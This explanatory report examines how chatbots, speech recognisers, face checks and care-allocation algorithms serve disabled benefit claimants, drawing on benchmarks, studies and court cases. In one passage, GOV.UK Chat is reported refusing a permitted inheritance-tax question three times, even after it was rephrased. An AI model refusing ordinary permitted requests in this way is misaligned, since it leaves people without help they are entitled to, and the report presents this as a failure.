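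Suppose a 68-year-old woman with low vision used to get the mobility part of PIP, but her award ended eight months ago because she missed a review form. She asks a chatbot, "I'm 68. Can I claim PIP?" The chatbot could reasonably say no, which is right for most people of 68, and suggest Attendance Allowance. She doesn't mention her old award because she doesn't know it matters. Four months later she loses the right to reclaim, and with it up to about £4,000 a year. If she had read a full account of who can claim, she would have seen the exception next to the rule. An adviser would probably have asked whether she had received PIP before.

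The way GOV.UK Chat finds its material could make this worse. The system splits about 100,000 GOV.UK pages by heading into roughly 700,000 passages and stores a numerical representation of each one's meaning. For each question, it retrieves the passages closest in meaning, and the language model writes an answer from them. If an exception is under its own heading, in a passage about people whose award has ended, the system may not retrieve it for a question that mentions only age. Cipriano's chatbot was given every document with every question, so its task was easier in this respect than a government chatbot's.

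The same pattern appeared when the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on behalf of taxpayers with low incomes, put tax questions to GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a question from an imagined pensioner with a pension of £33,000 who wanted to know whether to give back "my heating payment". The answer opened with a confident no, which is right only if the pension is the person's whole income, because the charge applies when total taxable income exceeds £35,000. The answer later suggested checking the threshold, but LITRG points out that a reader may stop after the first line.

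The Government Digital Service has designed Chat to ask a clarifying question when the user's question is ambiguous. Both of these questions are clear, but each leaves out the one fact that changes the answer. It would help more if Chat asked about the facts that could change a no to a yes before it told anyone that they cannot have something.

### How often the answers are right

The widest test of AI answers about UK public services is *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), from the Open Data Institute, a non-profit organisation in London, and its partners. A language model wrote its 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, phrasing the questions like real requests for advice on online forums. Seven of the 11 models tested answered 7,355 of the questions and the other four, all ChatGPT models, answered 500, although headlines cite the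 full 22,000.

The researchers used another AI model to split each chatbot answer into separate claims and compare them with the facts in the model answer. The score combines precision, the share of the claims that the model answer supports, with recall, the share of the model answer's facts that the chatbot covers. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a model answer contains 10 facts, and a chatbot makes 16 claims, 8 of which each match a different fact, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and the score is about 0.62.

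Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Median scores were higher, from 0.86 to 0.96, because a minority of very poor answers pulled the averages down. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the questions, so people got little warning when an answer was poor.

Some of the errors were about who qualifies for a benefit. The Open Data Institute reports that one model wrongly told users that anyone receiving other benefits for a child could not get Guardian's Allowance, which is paid to people bringing up a child whose parents have died. Another told a pregnant woman she could get a Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available.

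The test reveals little about disability benefits because Majithia and colleagues combine the scores for all 16 subject areas. Their imagined questioners differ in age, education, digital skills, occupation, income and region, but not in disability. The models also answered from their training, without looking anything up on GOV.UK, and AI companies have since released stronger models.

GOV.UK Chat looks things up, which should help. Its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the last figure the Government Digital Service published before launch. The 90% is stricter than it first appears, because assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the failures were answers that covered only part of the question. However, the missing part may be the exception that the claimant needs. Chat answered 88% of the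 questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, about 79 in every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none.

Outside testers, using small samples, have been less impressed. LITRG got a good answer about tax on bank interest, but Chat wrongly told it that giving a house to a sister would never lead to capital gains tax. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? found that an answer about rental income left out the choice between a £1,000 allowance and actual expenses. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) reported complaints by the tax expert Dan Neidle about misleading answers on tax-free childcare. All these testers asked about tax. The Government Digital Service lists benefits among the three subjects people ask about most, but its 90% accuracy figure is an average across all topics,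 so there is no separate figure for disability benefits.

### The price of checking

Chat's main protection against wrong answers is a link to the source and a reminder to check it. A sighted person with good English can do this in a few seconds, or perhaps a minute on a long page. A screen reader user has to find the link, open the page, move through its headings, listen to the relevant passage and return to the chat. Screen reader users with an external keyboard on Android may not be able to open the link.

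As a plausible but invented example, suppose one answer in ten is wrong. If each check takes one minute, finding a wrong answer takes ten minutes on average. If each check takes ten minutes, it takes an hour and forty minutes. Most sensible people would give up well before that, especially if fatigue limits what they can do in a day. So even if a chatbot is equally accurate for everyone, disabled users may be left with more of its errors. The temptation not to check is strong in any case. At the launch of the Open Data Institute's research, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned about people trusting answers that merely sound plausible, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

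Users also bear the consequences of a chatbot's mistakes. Which? explains that a taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer from Chat still owes the tax and possibly a penalty. Because the app keeps telling people to check its answers, blaming the chatbot is unlikely to work. A missed benefit can be harder to put right than a tax mistake, because the tax authority may eventually send a bill, but nobody writes to the woman of 68 to say she could have claimed.

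Making answers quicker to check would reduce the problem. A chatbot could quote the sentence of guidance it relied on, so that a blind user could check the answer by listening for a few more seconds. Cipriano's chatbot could already quote directly from its documents. The answer would also need to list the main exceptions, because a quotation would not reveal an exception in another passage.

### Readers who need simpler words

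A learning disability makes it harder to understand new or complex information. Aphasia, which often follows a stroke, can affect finding words, understanding speech, reading and writing. People with either, and people who read poorly for other reasons, may struggle with a page of benefit rules. Unlike a page, a chatbot lets them ask in their own words and ask again. LITRG's imagined pensioner wrote "heating payment", and Chat recognised this as the Winter Fuel Payment.

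But the user has to compose a question first. Ten of Cipriano's sixteen participants said that building an understanding through the chatbot depended on knowing what to ask and how. For someone with aphasia, choosing from a list of topics may be much easier than composing a sentence. Refusals add to the difficulty because the user has to try again. When the Which? writer asked how to reduce inheritance tax, Chat refused twice, then told her to rephrase, and refused again when she did. Someone who needed ten minutes to type the first question may give up instead of rephrasing it.

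Literal answers also cause problems. When asked whether someone starts paying tax on earnings of £12,570 a year, Chat answers no. That is correct, because tax starts on the next penny, but Which? notes that it could mislead someone trying to work out when deductions will begin. Someone who takes language very literally is less likely to guess what the answer left out.

Long answers are another obstacle, but shortening them can leave out conditions. In the Open Data Institute's test, Claude 4.5 Haiku, the most accurate model on average, made almost 17 more claims per answer than the reference answers contained. When the researchers showed the models three examples of shorter answers, six of the eleven made fewer claims, and five of those six became less accurate. Three of them lost about one point out of a hundred, and the other two lost more than four.

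Easy Read goes further than plain English. It uses short sentences with one idea each, usually next to a picture. Good producers test it with people with learning disabilities. Language models can imitate the style, but it is less clear whether readers understand the result. In 2024 Paloma Martínez, Alberto Ramos and Lourdes Moreno trained a version of the Llama 2 model to rewrite Spanish texts as Easy Read. An expert in adapting texts guided the evaluation. Expert review can catch bad style, but it cannot show what a person with a learning disability understands from the text.

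A 2025 study by Yue Guo and colleagues tested how well 150 members of the public understood plain-language summaries of medical research. They rated the AI-written summaries about as highly as the human-written ones, but understood the human-written ones better. The study did not specifically recruit disabled people and covered only medicine, so the result may not apply to Easy Read documents about benefits. Still, Cipriano's participants similarly liked the chatbot but learned less from it.

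Which? reports that Chat does not translate its answers because the UK government cannot yet guarantee that the translations would be accurate. Rewriting benefit rules as Easy Read is also a kind of translation, and its readers are among the least able to check it against the original. AI could reasonably draft a fixed Easy Read page for an expert and some of its intended readers to correct. But when a chatbot writes a new version for each question, there is no time for them to correct it.

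### Someone who can ask back

A good adviser could have helped the woman with the lapsed PIP award by asking a single question. But claimants do not always reach a good adviser. A UK parliamentary committee found that DWP's customer service in 2023–24 was particularly poor for people claiming disability benefits, including PIP. For someone who cannot manage a long phone queue, an answer from Chat late in the evening may well be better than any other help they can get.

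The chatbot's effect on the phone line therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Horton reports government research suggesting that Chat could answer up to half of routine enquiries. If advisers spend the time this saves on complicated cases, disabled claimants could benefit without using the app. If departments cut staff to match, the people who still phone will have harder questions and fewer advisers to ask. They would include people without a suitable smartphone, whom the Government Digital Service currently directs to the GOV.UK website.

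Chat cannot yet pass anyone to a person. In the pilots, some users wanted an adviser who could see their records, and the Government Digital Service says it is working in the longer term on connecting people to the right department within the same chat. This handover will be more useful to disabled people if the conversation goes with them, so that a person with aphasia does not have to explain everything twice, and if Chat offers it after the first failed question.

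It should also come with every answer that tells someone they cannot claim. Someone wrongly told they can claim will find out when DWP turns them down, but someone wrongly told they can't will probably never apply, and nobody at DWP will know they asked.

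## How often do speech and face recognition fail disabled people?

Unlike a chatbot, which receives a question as the user typed it, a phone assistant relies on speech recognition, and a mistake there can misdirect the caller before any benefit rule is applied. How often that happens depends mainly on the voice. Recognisers trained on atypical speech now get roughly one word in ten wrong, on average, for people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy. Ordinary recognisers can get most words wrong for a person with severe dysarthria. Agencies that run voice assistants publish much more about how many calls the assistants handle than about which callers the assistants fail to understand.

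### How a recogniser turns sound into words

A microphone measures changes in air pressure thousands of times a second. A speech recogniser cuts these measurements into overlapping slices, typically 25 thousandths of a second long, and works out how much energy each slice has at low, middle and high pitches. A neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts then turns these energy patterns into text.

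The network chooses a word based on how well it fits the sound and how likely it is in that place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caller whose consonants are weak says "I'm ringing about my PIP". The sound fits "PIP" twice as well as "tip", but "tip" is ten times as common in the training text. Multiplying fit by frequency gives "tip" a score of 10 and "PIP" a score of 2, so the recogniser writes "tip". Older systems did this multiplication explicitly. Newer ones learn the balance inside a single network, but they still favour common wording.

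Guessing words from context helps a speech recognition system understand most callers, because it can fill in a word drowned out by a passing lorry. Dysarthria can blur consonants, slow speech down, flatten its pitch or make it breathy, so the sound matches every candidate word less well and the system relies more on context. It can then produce a fluent sentence that the caller never said.

Training data explain much of the difference. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 2008 and 2023, the largest public English collection of dysarthric speech fit for standardised training and testing had 22 hours from 16 people. Over those years, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of five for speakers without dysarthria and by a factor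 of three for speakers with it, so the relative gap grew.

### What a word error rate leaves out

Word error rate (WER) counts wrong, missing and extra words but ignores meaning. If a claimant says "my payment has not stopped" and the recogniser transcribes this as "my payment has now stopped", only one word in five is wrong, a WER of 20%, but the meaning is reversed. Transcribing it as "payment not stopped" would keep the meaning but give a WER of 40%, because two words are missing.

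The same thing happens in real transcripts. Zheng and colleagues compared two systems' transcripts of the question "how do you spell exercise". One wrote "how do you feel exercise", with a word error rate (WER) of 20%, and the other wrote "how to spell exercise", with a WER of 40%. On a measure of preserved meaning that they fitted to human ratings, the first scored 42% and the second 90%. WER is therefore a poor way to judge one sentence, but the two measures agreed closely across 29 systems (a correlation of −0.96), so it is a fair way to rank recognisers.

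Some researchers prefer the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words and so penalises near misses less. The Speech Accessibility Project, which collects recordings of people with speech disabilities, made CER the main measure in its 2026 competition because it matches human judgements better. But CER still understates the error about the claimant's payment, because changing "not" to "now" alters only one character in 26, a CER of about 4%.

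The chance of an error also grows with each question in a call. Suppose a phone assistant asks for the reason for the call, a National Insurance number, a date of birth, a postcode and a confirmation. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At the 97% that DWP reports for its speech recognition, the figure would be 86%. For a caller whose answers the system recognises half the time, it would be 3%.

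If recognition failures are random, one retry raises the success rate of a step from 90% to 99%, and of the whole call to 95%. But a speech recogniser that cannot make out a person's consonants will probably fail on them again, so retries are least useful to the callers who have the most trouble being understood. Asking fewer questions is a more reliable remedy.

### The best systems on atypical speech

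The Speech Accessibility Project's 2025 challenge gave researchers a common test of speech recognition. The challenge used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, ALS (the most common form of motor neurone disease) or the effects of a stroke. Twenty-two teams submitted working systems. The final ranking depended on recordings of 50 speakers who were not in the training data, saying sentences that were not in it either.

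The best off-the-shelf model, Whisper large-v2, had a word error rate (WER) of 17.82%. The winning team reached 8.11% by further training (fine-tuning) an existing recogniser from the chip company Nvidia on the project's recordings. Switching to a newer off-the-shelf model is a less dependable way to reduce errors. Whisper large-v3, a later version, did worse than large-v2, at 22.81%.

The 8.11% figure makes the technology look slightly better than it is. People with Parkinson's disease recorded about three-quarters of the speech, because the project recruited only them for most of the recording period. The scoring also capped the WER at 100% for each recording. It compared each transcript with two correct versions, one with hesitations and one without, and counted the better result. Results varied widely between people. Among speakers with Parkinson's, the winning system's average WER was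 9.61% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, which happens when a system transcribes most people well and a few very badly. The test included too few speakers with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke to report separate results for them.

The 2026 challenge corrected the balance. Its test speakers include 66 people with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 who have had a stroke and only 13 with Parkinson's disease. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026), by a team from the company Eloky that entered the challenge, reports a WER of 11.69% on the first of two test sets, compared with 21.53% for the organisers' baseline. The organisers had not released results for the second set when the paper was written. Both error rates are higher than in 2025, but the speakers are harder to recognise, so the increase does not show that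 the technology has got worse.

The Eloky team also entered systems that transcribe speech live on ordinary processors. The best of these got about 8% of characters wrong, nearly as accurate as the slower versions, and their typical delays totalled less than a second. The need for speed and the cost of hardware are therefore weak reasons to run a public phone line on a recogniser that wasn't trained on atypical speech.

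### Why averages hide the most severe cases

Nguyen and colleagues sorted 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed their speech, then tested a different recogniser on the same people before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the share of characters this second recogniser got wrong on sentences that were new to it.

| Characters Whisper got wrong | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
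|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |

Over all 124 people, the fine-tuned recogniser got 6.4% of characters wrong, but for one speaker in five the error rate was almost five times as high. An agency that saw only the overall figure could wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Fine-tuning helped the speakers who were hardest to recognise most, removing 41% of their errors compared with 20% in the easiest group. The Eloky team acknowledges that it is untested whether the remaining error rates are low enough for everyday use, and recommends using such systems to support human communication partners, not to replace them.

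It found that when new speakers said sentences other people had said in the training data, the CER was 2.6%, compared with 6.4% for new sentences. The familiar sentences were shorter, which explains some of the gap, but part of it remained after matching for length. This finding could be useful to phone lines, because callers to a benefits line make a limited number of requests, such as reporting a change of address or asking when a payment is due. An agency could pay people with atypical speech to record those requests and train its recogniser on them. Answers to open questions would still be hard to recognise.

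Human listeners can also struggle to understand severely dysarthric speech. Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, studied one Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria, who both read aloud and talked freely. Three leading recognisers, including Whisper large-v3 and Google's Chirp 3, had average word error rates above 70%, and so did the human listeners. After fine-tuning on the speaker's own recordings, the recognisers did better than the listeners, though their error rates were still above 23%.

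*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* describes an even harder case, a Czech speaker who breathes through an opening in the windpipe. The 2026 study used recordings of one to three words. Strangers had a character error rate (CER) of 118%, meaning they made more errors than there were characters. Four of the speaker's own assistants averaged 71%. The best assistant had a CER of 42%, beating the personalised model. That assistant was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face and knew what the speaker was likely to say.

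When a voice assistant fails, the usual safeguard is to pass the caller to a human adviser. These studies cover only two people, but they suggest that the adviser may not understand the caller either. Asking yes-or-no questions and checking each answer helps a lot, but some callers also need a service that doesn't depend on the adviser understanding their speech. Relay services offer this. In the UK, a caller can type while an assistant reads the words to whoever answers. The United States also has speech-to-speech relay, in which a trained operator repeats what the caller says.

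### Training a recogniser on one voice

The Dutch speaker's improvement came from personalisation, and other studies have found gains of similar size. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of Whisper on the speech of eight people with dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy or ALS. Its average WER was 71%. The researchers then fine-tuned it, first on the other speakers with dysarthria and then on the person who would use it, and the average fell to 32%.

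That 32% uses the best of several models for each person, and identifying the best one would take a further test. The average across all the models was 36.5%, still about half the original rate. Results varied widely between people. One man's word error rate fell from 149% to 57%, which would still leave him repeating himself constantly. Personalisation made recognition slightly worse for another man, whose speech was close to typical, raising his rate from 7% to 9%.

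The price is recording time. Starting from a model that already knew other people's dysarthric speech, Raja and colleagues needed 128 recordings from a person to match what took 256 without that head start. Estimates elsewhere run from minutes to weeks of work:

- *EvolveCaptions* (2025), which concerns captions for deaf people's speech, cites a study by Jimmy Tobin and Katrin Tomanek in which three to four minutes of a person's own speech gave most participants usable accuracy.
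- The German speaker in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) recorded 92 hours. With 1.4 hours of that, the WER was 15.8%, and with all of it 9.7%.
- In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), a researcher with a speech disorder built a personal recogniser on one consumer computer and reached a WER of 12.4% on sentences it had not met before.

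Most of the benefit seems to come from the first recordings, since the German speaker recorded about 65 times as much speech to remove the last six points. But reading clearly for an hour is hard for someone whose speech muscles tire, and people with a progressive condition may have to record again as their speech changes.

Personal models also belong to the user rather than the agency. Someone who calls the benefits line twice a year cannot train its recogniser, which does not adapt to their voice between calls. Until agencies let callers use their own recogniser, for instance by accepting text from the caller's phone, personalisation will help disabled people at home, at work and with friends sooner than it helps them when they call a government department.

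### Stammering, and what counts as correct

The correct transcript is less obvious for people who stammer. If someone says "I I want to to go", a verbatim transcript keeps the repetitions, while an intended transcript reads "I want to go". Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognisers against both versions of 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stammer. Nvidia's Canary was best at the intended version, with a word error rate of 13.85%. A different Nvidia model was best at the verbatim version, with 17.2%, but came fifth on the intended version, with 27.4%.

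The difference comes from how the models work. Canary and Whisper use the words they have already written to predict the next one, so they tend to smooth out repetitions. The model that did best on verbatim speech relies more on the sound at each moment, so it keeps them. Smoothing can fail, though. When a person repeated parts of "I had therapy", Canary wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat". Repeated phrases and broken syllables caused the most trouble, and drawn-out sounds the least.

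According to *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026), people who stammer prefer transcripts of what they meant to say for communication, while speech therapists rely on verbatim ones. A phone assistant that only has to direct a call should aim for the intended wording. The choice is harder when a department keeps an interview transcript as evidence for a claim. Repetitions on the page can make a truthful person look evasive, but a model that removes them can replace what the person said with something plausible, so the department would need to keep the recording as well.

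Many phone assistants also treat silence as the end of a turn, so a person who stammers may be cut off mid-word during a block, when no sound comes out. Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people who stammer for a 2023 paper and found that speech systems often interrupted them. The researchers adjusted an existing consumer recogniser so that it interrupted 79% less often and its word error rate on stammered speech fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. An agency could ask its supplier for the same adjustments. Allowing longer pauses would also help callers with aphasia who are searching for a word.

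### Telling the system about the diagnosis

Benefit departments often know why a caller's speech is unusual, since the diagnosis is in the claim. Newer audio models accept written instructions along with the sound, so it seems sensible to include the diagnosis. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models and 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. Some prompts named the diagnosis, and others added clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants or a breathy voice.

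Hardly any model improved meaningfully when given clinical details about the speaker, and five got significantly worse. One of them, which reasons in writing before it answers, had a word error rate about 20 points higher with the details. The only model that seemed to gain a lot had been describing the recordings instead of transcribing them until a prompt gave it a clear task. For two models, the researchers also tried replacing the details with another person's diagnosis or unrelated text of the same length. The wrong diagnosis did no better than the right one, and the unrelated text did almost as much damage as either, because the models were reacting to the extra text and not to its meaning.

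Fine-tuning on dysarthric speech worked far better, cutting one model's word error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%. Adding the clinical details after fine-tuning made no significant difference on average, although it did help with the hardest recordings. A department therefore has little reason at present to pass a caller's medical details to its voice assistant, and withholding them is also better for privacy. It would gain more by working on training data.

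### What government phone lines report

The best-documented government voice agent belongs to the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits. Its national phone line has a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions in spoken conversation. Automated systems handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 financial year, up from about 300,000 the year before, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), a report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. Another US agency, the Internal Revenue Service, introduced voicebots in 2022, including one that can set up a payment plan.

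The Inspector General found the SSA's published figures accurate and its phone service improved. The agency served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. Staff spoke to about 33 million of them, which leaves about 35 million, half the total, for automation. By the same arithmetic, staff served around 38 million callers in 2024, so the whole increase came from automated calls. (The comparison is rough, because the 2024 figures come from an older phone system that the auditors did not check.)

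About 25 million further calls ended without service. That count covers people who hung up while waiting for a member of staff, missed a callback, never received one or got a busy message, but it has no category for callers who gave up because the bot could not understand them. If the agency records such a call as handled by automation, the call counts as served, much as a hang-up can count as a success in DWP's deflection figure.

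In 2025, 87% of the callers who answered the SSA's satisfaction survey said the agency had resolved their issue at the first contact, but the SSA offers the survey only to people who have spoken to an employee, so it also leaves out callers who dealt only with the bot. Those callers can leave feedback on the website, though someone who phones because they cannot use the website is unlikely to do that.

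KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that John McGing, a former Social Security Administration employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid being overpaid. The agency's phone bot gave him stock answers to other questions and did not respond when he pressed keys. He reached an agent only when the bot malfunctioned. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up the data behind it first.

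The bot apparently heard McGing well enough, but he had difficulty with its answers. A caller with dysarthria faces problems with both recognition and answers, and cannot use the keypad, which would suit them best, because it does not work. Savin, Freitag and Borus (2026), in *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, interviewed 52 benefits specialists at 32 organisations that together represent more than 8,000 disability claimants. The specialists thought the agency's 2025 changes, which also included large staff cuts, fell disproportionately on groups including people with psychiatric, cognitive or communication disabilities. Savin and colleagues recommend that such callers be able to bypass the automated system for a traditional menu or a person, and that the agency publish how many callers abandon their calls alongside its average waiting times. They interviewed only representatives,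 so claimants without one may have fared worse.

The Social Security Administration's average time to answer calls, however, fell to 5.6 minutes in the 2026 financial year, with speech recognition and automatic routing handling 40% of calls, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). For July 2026, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported 0.6 minutes. In both figures, the agency counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited no time, although in September 2025 a callback took about an hour to arrive. Still, waiting an hour for a callback is much easier on a person with chronic pain or fatigue than spending an hour on hold. For a disabled caller with typical speech and a common question, the line is very probably better than it was in 2024.

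In the UK, DWP's voice assistant mainly directs calls, so it can fail at fewer steps. HMRC's phone lines also ask callers to say what they want. Neither DWP's 97% figure nor the SSA's figures separate people with atypical speech from everyone else. The Inspector General confirmed the SSA's number of calls and waiting times but did not audit its phone platform, so the report has no evidence on which callers the bot understands.

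The benchmarks suggest that such a test might find that callers with mild dysarthria mostly get through, and that those with severe dysarthria mostly fail unless the supplier has fine-tuned the recogniser, and often even then. Recognition may well be worse on phone lines than in the benchmarks, because a traditional call carries only a narrow band of sound and loses much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f". An agency can limit the damage cheaply by keeping the keypad working and offering to connect callers to a person after one failed attempt.

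### Proving identity with a face

A claimant who gets past the phone line may still have to prove who they are. In a typical online check, the software finds the face in the claimant's selfie and tests whether it is a live person rather than a photograph, often by asking them to blink or turn their head. It then converts the face into a list of numbers, compares that list with one made from their passport or driving licence photo, and passes the claimant if the two are similar enough. Requiring a closer match keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine claimants.

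Face recognition can fail disabled people before the software compares their face with their ID photo. A blind person has to fit an ID card into a frame they cannot see, without glare, and then centre their own face. Spoken directions such as "move left" make this possible for some, if the app has them. A tremor can blur the picture. Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to blink when the app asks, and others cannot turn their head. If someone has a facial difference, whether from birth, burns, surgery or injury, the software may not detect their face or may not match it to an old passport photo. Wired reported in October 2025 on people with facial differences who had such problems, including a woman with Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, which affects the muscles of the face. A Connecticut licensing office's system kept rejecting her picture.

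It is hard to say how often speech and face recognition fail disabled people, because the large tests compare other groups. In 2024 a team working with the US General Services Administration published a study of five commercial identity checks involving 3,991 people. It compared results by age, gender, race or ethnicity, and skin tone, but not by disability. Only two of the five products performed equally across all those groups, and one of the two wrongly rejected 10.5% of genuine users. If a check fails one in ten people in the general public, it probably fails at least as large a share of people who cannot see the frame or cannot blink.

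India's Supreme Court ruled on such failures in April 2025, in *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*. Prasun, who survived an acid attack, had tried to open a bank account in 2023, but the bank's digital identity check required her to blink at the camera, which she could not do. The court heard her case together with that of Amar Jain, a blind lawyer. It held that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life, and gave the government and its regulators 20 directions. These include offering other ways to prove that a live person is present, having humans review rejected applications, accepting a thumbprint in place of a signature, and keeping a paper option. In August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India amended its rules to require that liveness checks do not exclude people with special needs.

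Human review is probably the most valuable of these, because it covers impairments that nobody thought of when designing the check. Other services mostly offer alternatives that don't use a camera. GOV.UK One Login, the UK government's sign-in system, lets people answer security questions online or take their documents to a Post Office, and its US counterpart, Login.gov, also offers checks at post offices. Security questions usually draw on financial or official records, so they can fail people who have never had credit or a job. Checks at a counter work for almost any face, but people have to travel to them. KFF Health News describes a woman in Texas who stopped receiving her Social Security payments after her bank changed its routing number. She had to borrow money from her family and travel half an hour to an office to prove who she was. For someone who needs an accessible taxi or a companion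 to make that trip, a video call with trained staff would be a fairer substitute for the selfie.

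## What happens when software helps decide disability benefits and care?

Officials reading files and nurses visiting people at home used to decide what benefits and care disabled people received, but some agencies now use software for part of this work. In Arkansas, Idaho and Tennessee, courts ruled against state agencies whose software had cut disabled people's care or ended their health cover. Tools that find evidence for an official, or pick out claims likely to succeed, carry less risk, although agencies publish little about how well they work. With all of these tools, much depends on whether a person who notices a mistake has the power to change the result.

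### Where a person's circumstances get lost

Some agencies use a budget formula to decide how many hours of care or how much money a person gets. An assessor asks set questions, and the software sorts or adds up the answers. The questionnaire may leave out a serious difficulty, such as spasms that wake someone at night, or the assessor may tick the wrong box. The formula can also put people with very different lives in the same band. For example, using invented numbers, a score of 10 to 14 might bring 20 hours of care a week and a score of 15 to 18 might bring 32. Going from 14 to 15, perhaps because an assessor recorded "a lot of help" with eating instead of "some help", would then add 12 hours a week.

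An evidence tool searches, labels or sorts documents, and an official makes the decision. The official may never open a page that the tool missed. The tool is more likely to miss handwritten notes, poor scans and conditions described in the claimant's own words. People who rarely see a doctor because they cannot travel have fewer medical records, so there is less for the tool to find.

A renewal system checks whether people still qualify, usually by comparing official records, and then continues or ends their entitlement. Someone who could not read the letter asking for proof of income, or was in hospital when it came, can look the same in the data as someone who no longer qualifies. There may also be several ways to qualify, so someone who no longer qualifies in one way could wrongly lose the entitlement if the system doesn't check the others.

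### How Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with bands

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the states run it with federal money. In Arkansas, it pays for carers who help disabled people at home with washing, dressing, eating and getting out of bed. Before 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of care they would get.

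From 2016, a nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but an algorithm set the hours of care. It used about 60 of the symptoms, conditions and descriptions recorded in the answers, according to Colin Lecher's 2018 report for The Verge, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The method, called Resource Utilization Groups, sorts people into 23 groups. A person's medical conditions and treatments determine a broad category, such as needing a ventilator or having serious memory problems. A score for how much help they need with basic activities, such as eating and using the toilet, then determines their group within that category. Each group came with a fixed number of hours.

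Researchers had designed the groups to show which people tend to use more care than others. The method can rank people by need fairly well and still give everyone too few hours, because the state chose how many hours each group received.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after an assessment in 2016, although her condition had not improved. In a 2016 order, the federal judge D.P. Marshall described two others whose hours Arkansas had reduced, Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. Ledgerwood and others then sued in the state courts. They said the switch to software had reduced their hours by an average of 43%, according to the summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). That average covers only the people who sued, so it may overstate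 the reduction across the whole programme.

The litigation also exposed plain mistakes. Lecher reported that the company that built the state's software had left out a part of the method that dealt with diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours. The claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, described an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because he had no foot. A nurse deciding the hours in person would almost certainly not have treated a missing foot as a sign of good health. Nobody could have found the coding errors from a single letter, since each affected person saw only their own result.

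A state judge temporarily stopped the agency from applying the new rule to the claimants, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. To get the order, the claimants had to show that they would probably win and that the cuts would seriously harm them in the meantime. In May 2018 the trial judge ruled that the state had adopted the system without proper public notice, and barred it from using the rule. Neither court held that a formula may not set care hours, or decided how many hours anyone needed.

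Arkansas then moved to a simpler system that still used algorithms. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyers, the new system found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care. The earlier system had left most people with at least some help.

### Idaho's secret budgets and Tennessee's lost cover

In Idaho, Medicaid pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution, up to a yearly limit for each person. Assessors working for a contractor enter information about the person, and the state's budget software calculates the limit, as the US District Court for the District of Idaho explained in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. The lead claimant, K.W., was 30 years old when the case began, and an assessment had put his functional age at 15 months. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class action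 complaint*, the state cut some budgets by as much as 42% and treated its method of calculating them as a secret.

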